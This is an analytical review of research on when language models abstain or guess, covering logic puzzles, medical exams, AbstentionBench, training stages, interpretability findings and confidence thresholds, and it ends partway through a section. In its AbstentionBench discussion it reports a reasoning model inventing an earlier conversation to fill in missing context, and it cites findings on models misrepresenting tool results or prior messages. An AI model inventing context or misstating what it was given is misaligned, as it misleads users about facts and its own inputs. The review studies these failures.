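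A cleaner test would add "I don't know" to true-or-false questions about facts, such as whether Canberra is the capital of Australia. The science questions in *What the Abstention Option Measures* came closer to this. A small model chose "Cannot be determined" on 87% of them, which shows that a model can choose an option far too often even where it is never correct.

### How much the models knew about the questions they skipped

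To find out whether the models could have answered the true-or-false questions they had abstained on, Ling and colleagues asked those questions again without the "Unknown" option. The models got about 66% right, with results ranging from 52.5% for GPT-5.4-nano on FLD, which is no better than chance, to 83.4%.

Some of those right answers were luck. If a model knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions and guesses on the rest, half of its guesses will be right:

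0.66 = *k* + (1 − *k*) / 2

This gives *k* = 0.32. The researchers do the same calculation and estimate that the models could have answered correctly without guessing in about a third of the cases where they abstained. In the other two-thirds, it seems the models could only have guessed.

Even a third may be too high. The researchers removed the option in a follow-up message that told the model to "pay more attention and avoid mistakes", said the problem could be reasoned out, and required a choice of "True" or "False". The model therefore got a second attempt and was told that its first answer was wrong. It could also have scored above 50% without solving the problems. If most of the skipped conclusions were false, answering "False" whenever it found no proof would have beaten chance.

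Whether the models were wrong to abstain depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If a wrong answer loses one point, answering these questions earns 0.66 − 0.34 = 0.32 points on average, compared with zero for abstaining. If a wrong answer loses three points, answering earns 0.66 − 1.02 = −0.36, so abstaining is better. The two choices are equally good when the penalty is just under two points.

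The averages for all the true-or-false questions lead to a similar result.

| Per 100 questions | Two options | "Unknown" added |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 79.4 | 59.5 |
| Wrong | 20.6 | 6.0 |
| Abstained | 0 | 34.5 |
| Score if an error costs 1 | 58.8 | 53.5 |
| Score if an error costs 3 | 17.6 | 41.5 |

Adding an "Unknown" option removed about 20 right answers per 100 questions, but it also removed nearly 15 wrong ones. The models were right on 91% of the questions they answered, up from 79%. Someone who needed reliable answers would therefore prefer the version with the option, despite the 19.8-point drop in overall accuracy. That benefit is partly luck, since the prompt didn't mention a penalty or otherwise indicate how cautious to be.

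These numbers may not apply to the public versions of the models. Ling and colleagues accessed the models through a partner company that ran them on its own computers, and they report that this made the models perform very differently from the public versions.

### Whether models suppress an answer they have found

Ling and colleagues also argue that models often work out the right answer and then override it with "Unknown". They first asked the models why they had abstained. The models could reply that the question was too difficult for them or that nobody could answer it from the information given, and they chose the second reason 94.6% to 100% of the time. The researchers see this as a denial of an ability the models had, but a model that had wrongly concluded that the information was insufficient would give the same reply.

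The researchers then used a separate language model to judge whether each written chain of reasoning pointed to "true", "false" or neither. Adding "Unknown" lowered accuracy by about 20 points, while the share of reasoning that didn't point to the correct answer rose only from 34.4% to 37.0%. The reasoning may have stayed sound while the final answers changed, but the judge seems too crude to establish this. On the questions where models abstained, it classified 40.6% of the reasoning as pointing to the right answer and 37.4% as pointing to the opposite one, which the researchers acknowledge can't be distinguished from an even split.

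In another of the paper's examples, the reasoning itself went wrong. With two options, GPT-5.4-nano produced a five-step proof that a fictional character, Kendra, is presidential. With three options, its reasoning stopped at a step that no fact directly stated, and it answered "Unknown" without trying to derive that step. This looks like satisficing, and the model had not reached a correct conclusion that it could suppress.

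The third kind of evidence comes from inside Olmo 3 7B, an open model with 33 layers. A technique called the logit lens converts the hidden state at each layer into word probabilities, as if the model had to reply at that point. Adding the option made "UNKNOWN" much more probable, mainly in the last eight layers, which the researchers interpret as a late override. But only the prompt with the option mentioned "UNKNOWN", and it told the model when to choose it. Offering a word in the prompt naturally makes that word more probable, and a model's choice of the next word usually takes shape in its final layers. The researchers also concede that they did not check whether the middle layers contained the right answer.

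The increase in the last eight layers was largest in the version of Olmo fine-tuned on sample replies, at 13.9 on a logarithmic scale. It was 4.7 in the base model, which had only learned to predict text, and 0.6 in a version trained from the base model by reinforcement learning. Learning from sample replies may therefore teach a model to use the option more readily.

Results from Google's Gemma 4 models partly support this view. In the two smallest, training to follow instructions increased both accuracy and abstention. On FLD, each extra point of accuracy came with 0.8 to 1.5 more points of false abstention. In the two largest, accuracy still improved, with almost no increase in abstention. Ling and colleagues suspect that the training examples reward "I don't know" the same way for hard questions as for impossible ones, so smaller models learn to treat difficulty as a reason to abstain.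 That is plausible, but they didn't examine or vary the training examples to test it.

### Medical questions with the right answer removed

*CLEAR*, published in May 2026, found the opposite mistake. It tested 17 models on questions from Indian medical entrance exams, the US medical licensing exam and a series of difficult real cases in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* (*JAMA*). The researchers replaced each right answer with an option to abstain. On the *JAMA* cases, where the other three options were wrong, GPT-5.2 abstained about 50% of the time when the option read "None of the above", 25% when it read "I don't know" and 20% when it read "I need assistance". The model chose the right answer 78.5% of the time when it was listed.

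The number of wrong answers also mattered. GPT-5.2 chose "None of the above" in 84% of cases when there was one wrong answer, 63% when there were two and 51% when there were three. When the right answer was listed, adding wrong answers reduced accuracy much less, from 90% to 78.5%. The patient's history was the same each time, so the format clearly affected how often the model abstained. Across all 17 models, the average rate of choosing "None of the above" with three wrong answers was only 26%, about what random picking would produce.

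*CLEAR* subtracts this abstention rate from accuracy, calls the result the "humility deficit", and reports that it generally grows with a model's size. The measure is misleading because a model can improve in both accuracy and abstention and still get a worse score. The smallest Gemma 3 model chose the right answer on 31% of the *JAMA* cases and "None of the above" on 7%, for a deficit of 23 points. The largest had rates of 59% and 20%, for a deficit of 39 points. The paper's discussion also describes GPT-5.2 as having the lowest abstention rate of any model, but in the paper's results for these cases, GPT-5.2 had the highest rate of choosing "None of the above".

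Models have shown similar overconfidence on other medical tests. On MetaMedQA, from Griot and colleagues' *Large language models lack essential metacognition for reliable medical reasoning* (2025), models gave confident answers even when the correct one was missing. *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues, 2026) introduced MedQAbstain, which removes the right answer, adds "I abstain" as an option and presents the choice as a safety-critical decision with clinical consequences. Models rarely abstained, even when the researchers hid the question and left only the answer options.

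The results with hidden questions are the most telling, because medical knowledge can't help a model that can't see the question, and the prompt both allowed abstention and gave a strong reason for it. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that models recognize when they can't answer and need only permission to say so. The same kind of model does extremely well when exam questions are intact. In April 2026, Vals AI's *MedQA* leaderboard listed three models that answered more than 96% of licensing-exam questions correctly, and the company had stopped testing new models because scores had little room to improve. One explanation is that models have learned to pick the best answer on the list, which works on nearly every exam.

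### Rejecting the listed answers and lacking knowledge

"None of the above" and "I don't know" are different claims. A doctor who is sure a patient has gout, and sees four other diagnoses on the list, should choose "None of the above", because "I don't know" would be false. Choosing "None of the above" takes enough knowledge to reject every other option, so a model that seldom chooses it may lack that knowledge as well as being reluctant to abstain.

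*CLEAR* treats its three options as equivalent because each avoids a wrong diagnosis. It attributes the fall from 50% to 25% to 20% to a preference for options that leave the model with more authority. A simpler explanation is that GPT-5.2 knew the answer in most of the cases, so "None of the above" was the most accurate option. Researchers could distinguish these explanations using the 21.5% of cases that the model got wrong when the right answer was available. If the model avoids admitting ignorance, it should rarely say "I don't know" in those cases either.

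Another experiment in *CLEAR* gives better evidence of such avoidance. The prompt offered both options together and told the models to choose "None of the above" if they could confidently rule out all the answers, and "I don't know" if they weren't certain enough to make a diagnosis. On the *JAMA* cases, the models said "I don't know" 5% of the time on average and picked a wrong answer 71% of the time. GPT-5.2 said "I don't know" in fewer than 1% of cases. Because the prompt explained what each option was for, confusion between them can't easily account for such a low figure.

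Adding "I don't know" also changed how the models chose among the other options. On the *JAMA* cases, only four of the 17 models showed the pattern expected if uncertain models had simply switched to the new option, with fewer wrong answers or fewer choices of "None of the above". The rest hardly used "I don't know" and instead shifted between "None of the above" and the wrong answers, in either direction. GPT-5.2's wrong answers on these cases rose by 3 points when it replied directly and fell by 6 when it reasoned first. It answered only 400 questions from each source, so the 3-point rise is about 12 cases and could be noise. Some small models' wrong answers on the exam questions rose by 10 to 30 points, which is harder to dismiss.

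The wording of the option mattered a lot for GPT-5.2 on medical cases and very little for the models that Ling and colleagues tested on logic puzzles. These results are compatible because the logic puzzle instruction already allowed for an undetermined conclusion, so the label added no information. The label in the medical cases gave the reason for not making a diagnosis. Wording seems to matter when it changes what a model claims by choosing the option.

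### What an explicit option achieves

Neither kind of study compares the effect of adding an option to abstain with the effect of removing information. *Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison using four versions of each medical question: the original, one with an option to abstain, one without a key fact, and one with both changes. The prompt told models that exactly one option was correct and asked for their "best effort" to select it, which discourages abstaining.

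Machcha and colleagues measured uncertainty by building a set of plausible answers for each question, large enough to include the right answer about 90% of the time. A less certain model needs a larger set. Adding an option to abstain generally enlarged these sets more than removing the key fact did, and the researchers conclude that such options affect uncertainty more than missing information does.

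But an extra option also gives the set another possible member. When GPT-4.1-nano reasoned before answering clinical questions from AMBOSS, a private collection, the average set size rose from 5.71 answers to 6.71 with the extra option. We would expect a rise of exactly one if the set contained every available answer both times. Measured uncertainty can therefore rise just because the list is longer.

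Abstention rates are easier to interpret. The table gives results for four models on AMBOSS, with a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning.

| Model | Accuracy, no option → option | Abstained, full question | Abstained, key fact removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 46% → 25% | 56% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 48% → 43% | 15% | 21% |
| Phi-4 | 55% → 55% | 2% | 8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 82% → 82% | 0% | 0% |

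The same option made one model abstain on more than half of the questions and had no visible effect on another. Removing the key fact made the questions harder but increased abstention by no more than 10 points for any of the four models. GPT-4.1 got only 65% right when a fact was missing and the option was available, but it never abstained. The zero abstention rates for OpenAI's models may be unreliable, however. In one setting, the published figures for GPT-4o on AMBOSS are identical to four decimal places with and without the key fact, which suggests an error in the data.

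Worked examples affected abstention more than the missing fact. Before each real question, the researchers showed the models four similar questions with their answers. When the questions were complete, abstaining was never correct in the examples, and Qwen2.5 7B's abstention rate fell from 56% to 17%. When the questions lacked a key fact, abstaining was correct for about a quarter of the pool the examples came from. In that case, the same model's rate fell from 66% to 30%, while Qwen3 8B's rose from 8% to 27%. These two models seem to have matched their abstention rates to the examples, as the format view would predict.

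A small human check gave a similar result. Annotators examined 49 questions with a fact removed and judged that a clinician would hold off answering 38 of them. A Qwen model with the option to abstain did so on 5 of those 38 (13%) and on 2 of the other 11 (18%). Machcha and colleagues say the model rarely abstained unnecessarily. The samples are tiny, but they show no sign that it abstained more often where it should have.

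### Preferences that leave the answer open

The studies of logic and medicine used different models, so it is hard to tell how much of the contrast comes from the format. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, August 2026) reports both kinds of mistake in one group of four models: GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model OSS-120B.

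The questions were about ranked preferences. If someone prefers apples to bananas and bananas to cherries, we can infer that they prefer apples to cherries. If we know only that they prefer apples to both bananas and cherries, we can't tell how they rank the other two. The researchers asked both kinds of question about the same sets of preferences. One prompt didn't mention that a question might have no answer, one ended with "if known", and one listed several answers, including that there was not enough information to decide.

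With the first prompt, the models did much worse on the undetermined questions than on the others, and in several settings they got almost none of them right. They often relied on an assumption to answer. When neither of two bundles of items was clearly better, all four models nearly always favored the one with the single best item, even if that bundle contained only one item and the other contained 20. They seldom stated this assumption.

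Giving models a way to report that the answer was undetermined helped on some tasks but not others, and the multiple-choice version produced the largest gains. On incomplete rankings, listing "not enough information" as an option helped Gemini identify undetermined comparisons, but it led Claude to choose that option even when the ranking determined the answer.

The models' mistakes also depended on whether they had to produce a solution or choose one. In one task, they had to pair up two groups of people so that no two people would rather be with each other than with their assigned partners. Under stricter versions of this rule, a solution may not exist. Telling the models to return "null" in that case helped them recognize impossible problems, but also made them declare solvable ones impossible. When they chose from a list of candidate solutions, they rarely picked "none of the above",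 even when every candidate was wrong. The first result resembles the results on the logic puzzles, and the second resembles those on the medical exams.

One result does not fit the format view. When the prompt offered no option to abstain, GPT-5.2 and OSS-120B often answered that two items in an incomplete ranking couldn't be compared, because they stopped looking before they found the chain of preferences that connected them. They scored well on undetermined comparisons and poorly on the ones that had an answer. GPT-5.4-nano made a similar mistake about Kendra after the researchers had added "Unknown" to its choices, but GPT-5.2 and OSS-120B made theirs without being offered such an option.

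## How often models abstain when nothing in the prompt allows it

GPT-5.2 and OSS-120B sometimes said that nobody could rank two items, although the prompt hadn't offered that answer. This contradicts the strong claim that models abstain only when given explicit permission. Models also abstained unprompted on Pramono and colleagues' physics videos, at rates of 3% to 49%, but those videos test only one kind of task. AbstentionBench tests many more, and on most of them models abstained far more often.

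### How AbstentionBench works

Kirichenko and colleagues at Meta searched the literature for datasets in which abstaining is sometimes the right response. They shortlisted 82 and kept 20, which together contain more than 35,000 unanswerable questions as well as answerable ones. They tested 20 models, including GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 1.5 Pro and several sizes of Meta's Llama.

Many of the questions were already unanswerable, and the researchers made others unanswerable by deleting information. They cut some school math problems down to the final question, such as "How many bolts in total does it take?", and removed everything about the patient from questions in MediQ, a set of multiple-choice medical questions. They also kept the complete versions in the benchmark, so a model that declined every question would do badly on those.

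A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged whether each reply was an abstention. Its instructions defined abstention broadly, including replies that present several perspectives or give an approximate answer with a warning that the information may be out of date. For example, when asked to name the most innovative living inventor, Qwen2.5 32B called the matter subjective and then listed some candidates, which the researchers present as a proper abstention. Counting only plain "I don't know" replies would give a lower number.

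The judge also received a label showing whether the question called for abstention, with a warning that the label might be wrong. The label could have influenced its decisions on borderline replies, making models look better at distinguishing questions that call for abstention from those that don't. The judge's 88% agreement with human labels comes from a test on half of a 300-reply sample, all written by GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B in response to general questions. The sample included no replies from reasoning models and none to questions from the math and science sets built for the benchmark, so the judge may be less accurate on those replies.

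Most of the prompts don't appear to mention abstaining, but a few contain hints that it is an option. Questions about a passage from SQuAD 2.0 included an instruction to use only the information in the passage, which suggests that the answer may not be there. The original version of the benchmark's ambiguous-pronoun task lists "Ambiguous" as one of the choices. These hints can't explain why models abstain on the datasets that lack them.

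### The strong claim fails on most kinds of question

The table shows averages across all datasets for nine of the 20 models. The last two are reasoning models that other developers made from Llama and Qwen.

| Model | Accuracy on answerable questions | Correct abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 75% | 71% |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 69% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 74% | 68% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 77% | 67% |
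| o1 | 80% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70% | 66% |
| OLMo 7B | 56% | 54% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 70B | 81% | 46% |
| s1.1 32B | 80% | 43% |

No model in the study averaged below 43%. On most datasets, nearly all of a typical model's abstentions were on questions that called for them. For example, if a model abstained on 70 of 100 unanswerable questions and 95% of its abstentions were correct, it would decline only about four of 100 answerable questions.

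The strong claim, that models abstain only when given permission, is therefore false for ordinary text questions. Models often abstain without permission, and roughly when they should. A judge that is wrong about one reply in eight could shift these averages by several points, but it couldn't produce them if the models never abstained.

The results varied widely around these averages, however. Models almost always abstained when they should have on Known Unknowns, a set of questions about topics such as future events and unsolved problems, but almost never did on MediQ. Someone who tested models only on MediQ would conclude that the strong claim was true.

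Making models larger hardly helped. Llama 3.1 405B has about 50 times as many parameters as Llama 3.1 8B, but its correct abstention rate was only two points higher. Greater accuracy didn't reliably help either. More accurate models tended to abstain more on the incomplete school math problems but less on questions whose answers had changed since training. A likely reason for the latter is that they know the old answers better, so they have a plausible answer to give.

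### What each stage of training does

Kalai and colleagues' argument implies that post-training should do little to stop guessing, or even encourage it. Kirichenko and colleagues could check this with Tülu 3, a family of models whose developers released a copy after each stage of post-training. The developers started with a base version of Llama 3.1, fine-tuned it on sample replies, trained it on preferences between pairs of replies, and then used reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as math problems.

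| After this stage | 8B: accuracy | 8B: correct abstention | 70B: accuracy | 70B: correct abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 42% | 44% | 50% | 49% |
| Sample replies | 65% | 43% | 70% | 57% |
| Preferences | 74% | 53% | 79% | 67% |
| Checkable answers | 75% | 51% | 79% | 66% |

Overall, post-training made both models abstain more on unanswerable questions. Preference training helped most consistently, adding 10 points at each size. People may prefer replies that point out a problem over ones that ignore it, in which case training on their preferences would reward some abstention even if the developer didn't intend it.

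Only the final stage rewards right answers as Kalai and colleagues describe, and it lowered average abstention by just one or two points. The drop fits their theory, and Kirichenko and colleagues call it surprising, but it's small compared with the gains from preference training. If scoring is the main reason models guess, most of its effect must come from outside this stage.

Training on sample replies sharply reduced the smaller model's abstention on questions with missing details, though abstention rose for most other kinds. The researchers suspect that few of the sample replies were to incomplete questions. If so, a model learns to abstain on the kinds of question where its training included examples of abstaining, rather than from a general sense of when it lacks an answer. Tülu's training data included examples from CoCoNot, one of the datasets in AbstentionBench, so part of the improvement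 may come from training on similar questions.

### Why reasoning models abstained less

The two reasoning models that Kirichenko and colleagues could compare with their originals abstained much less, even though writing out their reasoning first ought to give them a better chance of noticing that a question is incomplete. DeepSeek R1 Distill, a version of Llama 3.3 70B, had a correct abstention rate of 46%, compared with 66% for the original. For s1.1, a version of Qwen2.5 32B, the rate was 43%, compared with 71%. The average drop, reported as 24%, is in percentage points; each model lost between 30% and 40% of its original's correct abstentions. Abstention also fell in math and science, the subjects in which reasoning models are strongest.

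Letting s1.1 reason for longer generally made it more accurate on answerable problems, but didn't increase abstention on the incomplete school math problems and reduced it on another set of unanswerable math problems. The researchers suggest that rewarding correct answers biases reasoning models toward giving definite answers. Such rewards can't be the direct cause here, because the makers of both models trained them to imitate reasoning that other models had written. The two models may instead have learned to give definite answers from solutions to problems that nearly always had one.

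The test itself probably contributed to the drop. If s1.1 was still reasoning after about 4,000 tokens (pieces of words), the researchers cut it off, inserted the words "Final Answer:" into its reply, and let it continue. "I don't know" is an unlikely continuation of that phrase, so this setup made s1.1 more likely to answer, and the original model was not tested this way.

Results for OpenAI's o1 also suggest that reasoning doesn't necessarily reduce abstention. Its correct abstention rate was 66%, only three points below GPT-4o's, and changing its reasoning effort had no consistent effect. OpenAI hasn't published enough about o1 to compare it with the same model before reasoning training.

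The written reasoning shows two different failures. One math problem asks how fast the top of a ladder sliding down a wall is moving when it is 3 meters above the ground. With the problem's opening sentences deleted, the question can't be answered. The reasoning in s1.1's reply mentions several times that the ladder's length is missing and raises the possibility that the user forgot to include it. It then tries lengths of 5 and 6 meters and works backward from the answer choices. The final answer is 6√2 meters per second, with no mention of the missing length.

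On the question about bolts, s1.1 went wrong earlier in its reasoning. It briefly noted that the question needed more context, then supplied some by referring to a discussion that had never happened ("maybe this is related to the bridge we were discussing earlier"). After speculating about the Golden Gate Bridge, the Channel Tunnel and the Three Gorges Dam, it answered 1,000,000. Permission to abstain might have helped with the ladder question, because s1.1 had already identified the problem there, but it would probably have helped less with the bolts, where s1.1 had made up the missing context.

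Kirichenko and colleagues tested how common such doubts were by giving the judge the reasoning as well as the answer. The judge then found more abstentions on both unanswerable and answerable questions. The extra abstentions on answerable questions were worst for s1.1, whose training encourages it to write "Wait" and criticize its own work. A doubt in the reasoning is weaker evidence that a model has recognized a problem than the ladder example suggests, because a model that expresses doubt about every question will also do so on the unanswerable ones.

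### What a system prompt added

When Kirichenko and colleagues added their system prompt, both standard and reasoning models correctly abstained more often, with little increase in misplaced abstention. This supports the weak claim, because the instruction led the models to abstain on many questions they should have declined but had previously answered.

But besides giving permission to abstain, the prompt told models that their knowledge ended in December 2023, that they couldn't offer personal opinions, and that they shouldn't pick from a list of choices unless the question supplied enough information. Each of these statements matches a category in the benchmark. A model that abstains after reading them may be applying a rule it was just given instead of acting on a problem it had already detected in the question.

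The experiment doesn't establish the researchers' conclusion that a prompt can't fix what they call a fundamental inability to reason about uncertainty. Models given the prompt still failed to abstain on many unanswerable questions, but they might have abstained on more of them with a different prompt. Their high abstention rates on Known Unknowns are also hard to reconcile with a general inability.

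### What is known about newer models

AbstentionBench's models date from 2025 or earlier. Later studies have borrowed its questions or its approach, but their prompts often mention abstaining, and those that do can't show how a model behaves when the prompt doesn't. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) evaluates a model trained to abstain, using 8,220 questions from AbstentionBench, 3,678 of them unanswerable. Every prompt included a sentence indicating how much an abstention was worth. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* tests eight recent Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT models, but offers an option to abstain on every question.

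System cards, the reports that developers publish about new models, are another possible source. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports results for Mythos 5.1 on the public part of AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions on 41 topics. The model had to answer from memory. It abstained less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave more right answers and more wrong ones.

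The card shows abstention rates only in a chart, but the net score puts an upper limit on them. Mythos 5.1's net score, the share of questions it got right minus the share it got wrong, was 0.57. It must have got at least 57% of the questions right, so it can't have abstained on more than 43%. If it got 10% wrong, for example, it got 67% right and abstained on 23%.

Anthropic doesn't state which prompt it used, so its results can't count as evidence that models abstain without permission. The standard prompt in *AA-Omniscience* (2025) tells the model to be clear if it doesn't know the answer or needs more context, and adds that "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". If Anthropic used that prompt, its models abstained with permission.

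The same card gives some indirect evidence that one of the failures in AbstentionBench has become rarer. In about 4,100 automated investigations, Mythos 5.1 misrepresented files, tool results or earlier messages significantly less than previous Claude models. Claiming to remember a conversation about a bridge when there was no such conversation is a mistake of this kind. But a model that no longer invents earlier messages can still guess at missing details.

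OpenAI's recent cards are less useful here. *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) each list a single test under hallucinations, covering cases that users had flagged. Users are more likely to report a confident mistake than a sensible "I don't know", so even detailed results from such cases wouldn't give a representative abstention rate.

Kalai and colleagues' SimpleQA experiments provide better figures for OpenAI's 2025 models. GPT-5 answered 49% of the questions correctly and averaged 0.05 points per question, with one point off for each error, which implies that it got about 44% wrong and abstained on about 7%. GPT-5-mini abstained on about three-quarters of the questions it failed to answer correctly, GPT-5 on about one in seven, and o4-mini on about one in 30.

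OpenAI published similar figures in 2025. According to Particle.news' *OpenAI Says Incentives Drive AI Hallucinations, Calls for Scoreboard Overhaul*, a GPT-5 model abstained on 52% of the questions in one test and o4-mini on 1%. The summary doesn't include the prompt. Pramono and colleagues' video test provides a figure for Google's models when the prompt doesn't mention abstaining.

| Model | Questions | Abstained | Did the prompt mention abstaining? |
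|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | AA-Omniscience, public part | 43% at most | Not stated |
| GPT-5-mini | SimpleQA | 63% | No |
| GPT-5 | SimpleQA | About 7% | No |
| o4-mini | SimpleQA | 3% | No |
| A GPT-5 model | OpenAI's 2025 test | 52% | Not stated |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Unanswerable physics tests | 30% | No |

These percentages show how much unprompted abstention can vary between models from one company. The strong claim is close to true for o4-mini on factual questions but plainly false for GPT-5-mini. The percentages can't be used to rank the models, because the right abstention rate differs between tests. A perfect model would abstain on all of the unanswerable physics tests, but every SimpleQA question has an answer, so the right rate there depends on how many answers the model knows.

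Prompts that don't mention abstaining can still differ in how much they discourage it. Moon found that small open models abstained less when the prompt included a line that restricted the form of the reply but didn't mention abstaining. Many factual tests ask for just the answer to make grading easier, so they may record less abstention than the same models would show in conversation.

### A default of declining in Claude 3.5 Haiku

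These results show that models abstain without permission, but they don't explain how. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes part of a mechanism that Anthropic researchers found in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024. They looked for features, which are patterns of activity inside the model that correspond to recognizable concepts, and traced how some features strengthen or weaken others.

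Researchers asked Haiku which sport Michael Jordan plays, then asked the same question about Michael Batkin, a name they had made up. The prompt asked for a one-word answer and didn't mention abstaining. Haiku answered "Basketball" for Jordan, but for Batkin it replied that it couldn't find a record of such a sports figure.

The researchers traced the difference to a group of "can't answer" features. The ordinary format of a conversation between a user and an assistant is enough to activate them, so Haiku declines by default. An unfamiliar name activates them more strongly. A familiar name activates other features, which represent a known person or a known answer, and these suppress the "can't answer" features so that the model can answer.

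To test whether the "known answer" features caused this behavior, the researchers artificially activated them during the question about Batkin. Instead of declining, Haiku said that he played chess.

Something similar can happen without any intervention. The researchers asked Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and it named a famous 2012 paper on image recognition that he didn't write. Asked the same about Josh Batson, one of the study's authors, it declined. The researchers think Karpathy's name was familiar enough to switch off the model's default of declining, so it produced a plausible title even though it couldn't recall a paper he had written. This default depends on whether the model recognizes the subject, which is only a rough guide to whether it can recall the particular fact.

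This counts against the strong claim, which implies that a model answers by default and abstains only when given permission. Haiku abstained by default, and familiarity with a name suppressed that default. Since the model already declines when a name is obscure, the mechanism suggests that permission would matter most when the model recognizes a name but lacks the requested fact, such as the birthday of a fairly well-known researcher. Permission might then make the model more likely to abstain, but the researchers didn't test whether it does.

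The finding comes from asking one model, Haiku, a few questions about people. The method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts tried, so other mechanisms may lead even Haiku to abstain. Nguyen and colleagues' ten models seem to do the opposite and tend to answer by default. Developers may have trained different defaults into different models, which could help explain why GPT-5-mini and o4-mini behave so differently.

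### Which questions draw abstention without permission

Kirichenko and colleagues give a full breakdown by type of question for Llama 3.1 8B, whose average was close to GPT-4o's.

| Why the question calls for abstention | Correct abstention |
|---|---|
| The answer may have changed since training | 95% |
| It is unclear what the user means | 82% |
| Nobody knows the answer | 79% |
| The answer is a matter of opinion | 73% |
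| The context lacks a necessary detail | 69% |
| The question has a false premise | 53% |

The high rate for outdated answers may be partly because the researchers used Llama 3.1's standard chat template, which includes the date the model's training data ends. In the next two categories, the wording of the question often makes the problem clear. A question about the 2050 Olympics is recognizably about the future, and a basketball fan who asks when "we" last missed a tournament hasn't named the team.

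False premises are harder to catch because the question looks normal. "When did George Orwell write *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer*?" names a famous author and a famous book. If other models have something like Haiku's switch, both names would suppress abstention, and a model would catch the mistake only by checking whether Orwell wrote the book.

The figure for missing details is an average of very different results. Llama 3.1 8B abstained on 91% of the incomplete school math problems, 70% of the harder math problems and 53% of the graduate-level science questions. The school problems were open-ended, while the other two sets came with answer choices and no option to abstain. The format may not fully explain the gap, because the subjects also differ. One science question had lost so much context that only "Where did they meet, and where is the chain heading?" remained, yet s1.1 chose "ribosome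 to the proteasome" and explained why.

MediQ combines the conditions under which models are least likely to abstain. The diseases are familiar, the choices all look reasonable, and exam questions in this form nearly always have an answer. The models that Cocchieri and colleagues tested on similar questions rarely abstained even when given the option, which suggests that permission alone wouldn't be enough to make models abstain on MediQ.

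Unprompted abstention is hardest to predict for questions about ordinary facts that a particular model hasn't learned. Such a question gives no sign of a problem, since another model may be able to answer it. Whether the model abstains depends on how well it can detect that it lacks the answer and how far its developer has trained it to say so.

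## Whether permitted abstention tracks what the model knows

If permitted abstention reflects self-knowledge, a model should skip the questions it would have got wrong. Researchers can test this by asking each question both with and without the option to skip it, as Koriat and Goldsmith did with people.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran et al., *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026) applies this design to four models and adds two phases. The questions were 1,000 SimpleQA items, rewritten with four choices each. One wrong choice was always unrelated to the question, such as "Golden Gate" for the winner of an engineering award, so that even a model with only partial knowledge could rule out at least one choice.

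### The same questions with and without a way out

In Phase 1 the models had to pick one of the four choices. The researchers recorded the probability each model gave its choice, then rescaled these probabilities using 1,000 other questions, so that answers with 70% confidence would be right about 70% of the time. They also showed each model its own answer and asked it to rate the answer in words, from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

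Phase 2 added a fifth choice, to abstain. The last column of the table gives an estimate of how many of the skipped questions each model would have got right, assuming its other answers stayed the same.

| Model | Right, forced choice | Right / wrong / abstained, with the option | Right among answers given | Right among skipped questions (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64% | 30% / 13% / 57% | 69% | 60% |
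| Gemma 3 27B | 55% | 42% / 31% / 27% | 57% | 50% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 68% | 14% / 4% / 82% | 77% | 66% |
| Qwen 80B | 66% | 40% / 16% / 44% | 71% | 59% |

(The paper gives slightly higher accuracy for the answers from Gemma and Qwen, but those figures don't match its own counts.)

All four models skipped somewhat harder questions than they answered, but the difference was small, and they would probably have got most of the skipped questions right. GPT-4o gave up about 34 right answers per 100 questions to avoid 23 wrong ones. That is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does about one and a half times as much harm as a right answer does good.

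### An implicit threshold

To find out what determined which questions the models skipped, Kumaran and colleagues used logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve to yes-or-no outcomes. For GPT-4o, the version with confidence as the only predictor is:

log-odds of abstaining = 2.75 − 4.87 × confidence

The odds are the chance of abstaining divided by the chance of answering, so log-odds of zero mean that the two are equally likely. On the curve, GPT-4o's chance of abstaining is 78% when its Phase 1 confidence was 30%, 58% when it was 50%, and 16% when it was 90%.

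A model's implicit threshold is the confidence level at which it is equally likely to answer or abstain. The threshold summarizes how cautious the model was. Nobody gave the models this number, and the analysis doesn't show that they contain it. The published thresholds are 77% for GPT-4o, 74% for DeepSeek, 67.5% for Qwen and 38% for Gemma.

The 77% threshold for GPT-4o is doubtful, because the equation above reaches zero at 56%. The researchers took 77% from a version of the equation that also included question difficulty, but difficulty barely improved the fit, so it shouldn't have moved the threshold by 20 points. For the other three models, the published equations do reproduce the published thresholds.

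Confidence might predict abstention only because both depend on something else, such as the topic. The researchers therefore compared it with other possible predictors: how often GPT-4o got the question right over 20 runs with the choices shuffled, how closely Wikipedia articles matched the question, and features of the question's wording. On a common scale, confidence had about ten times the effect of any other predictor. GPT-4o was evidently not just avoiding certain topics or questions that looked hard.

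But the other predictors were very weak, so confidence was still only a modest predictor despite being ten times as strong. On a measure of fit where 0 is useless and 1 is perfect, confidence alone scored 0.11 for GPT-4o. Confidence was also an imperfect guide to correctness. The AUROC, here the chance that a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one, was 0.75 for GPT-4o and 0.63 for Gemma. Since abstention only partly followed confidence, which itself only partly followed correctness, it isn't surprising that the models skipped so many questions they could have answered.

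### Raising and lowering confidence from inside

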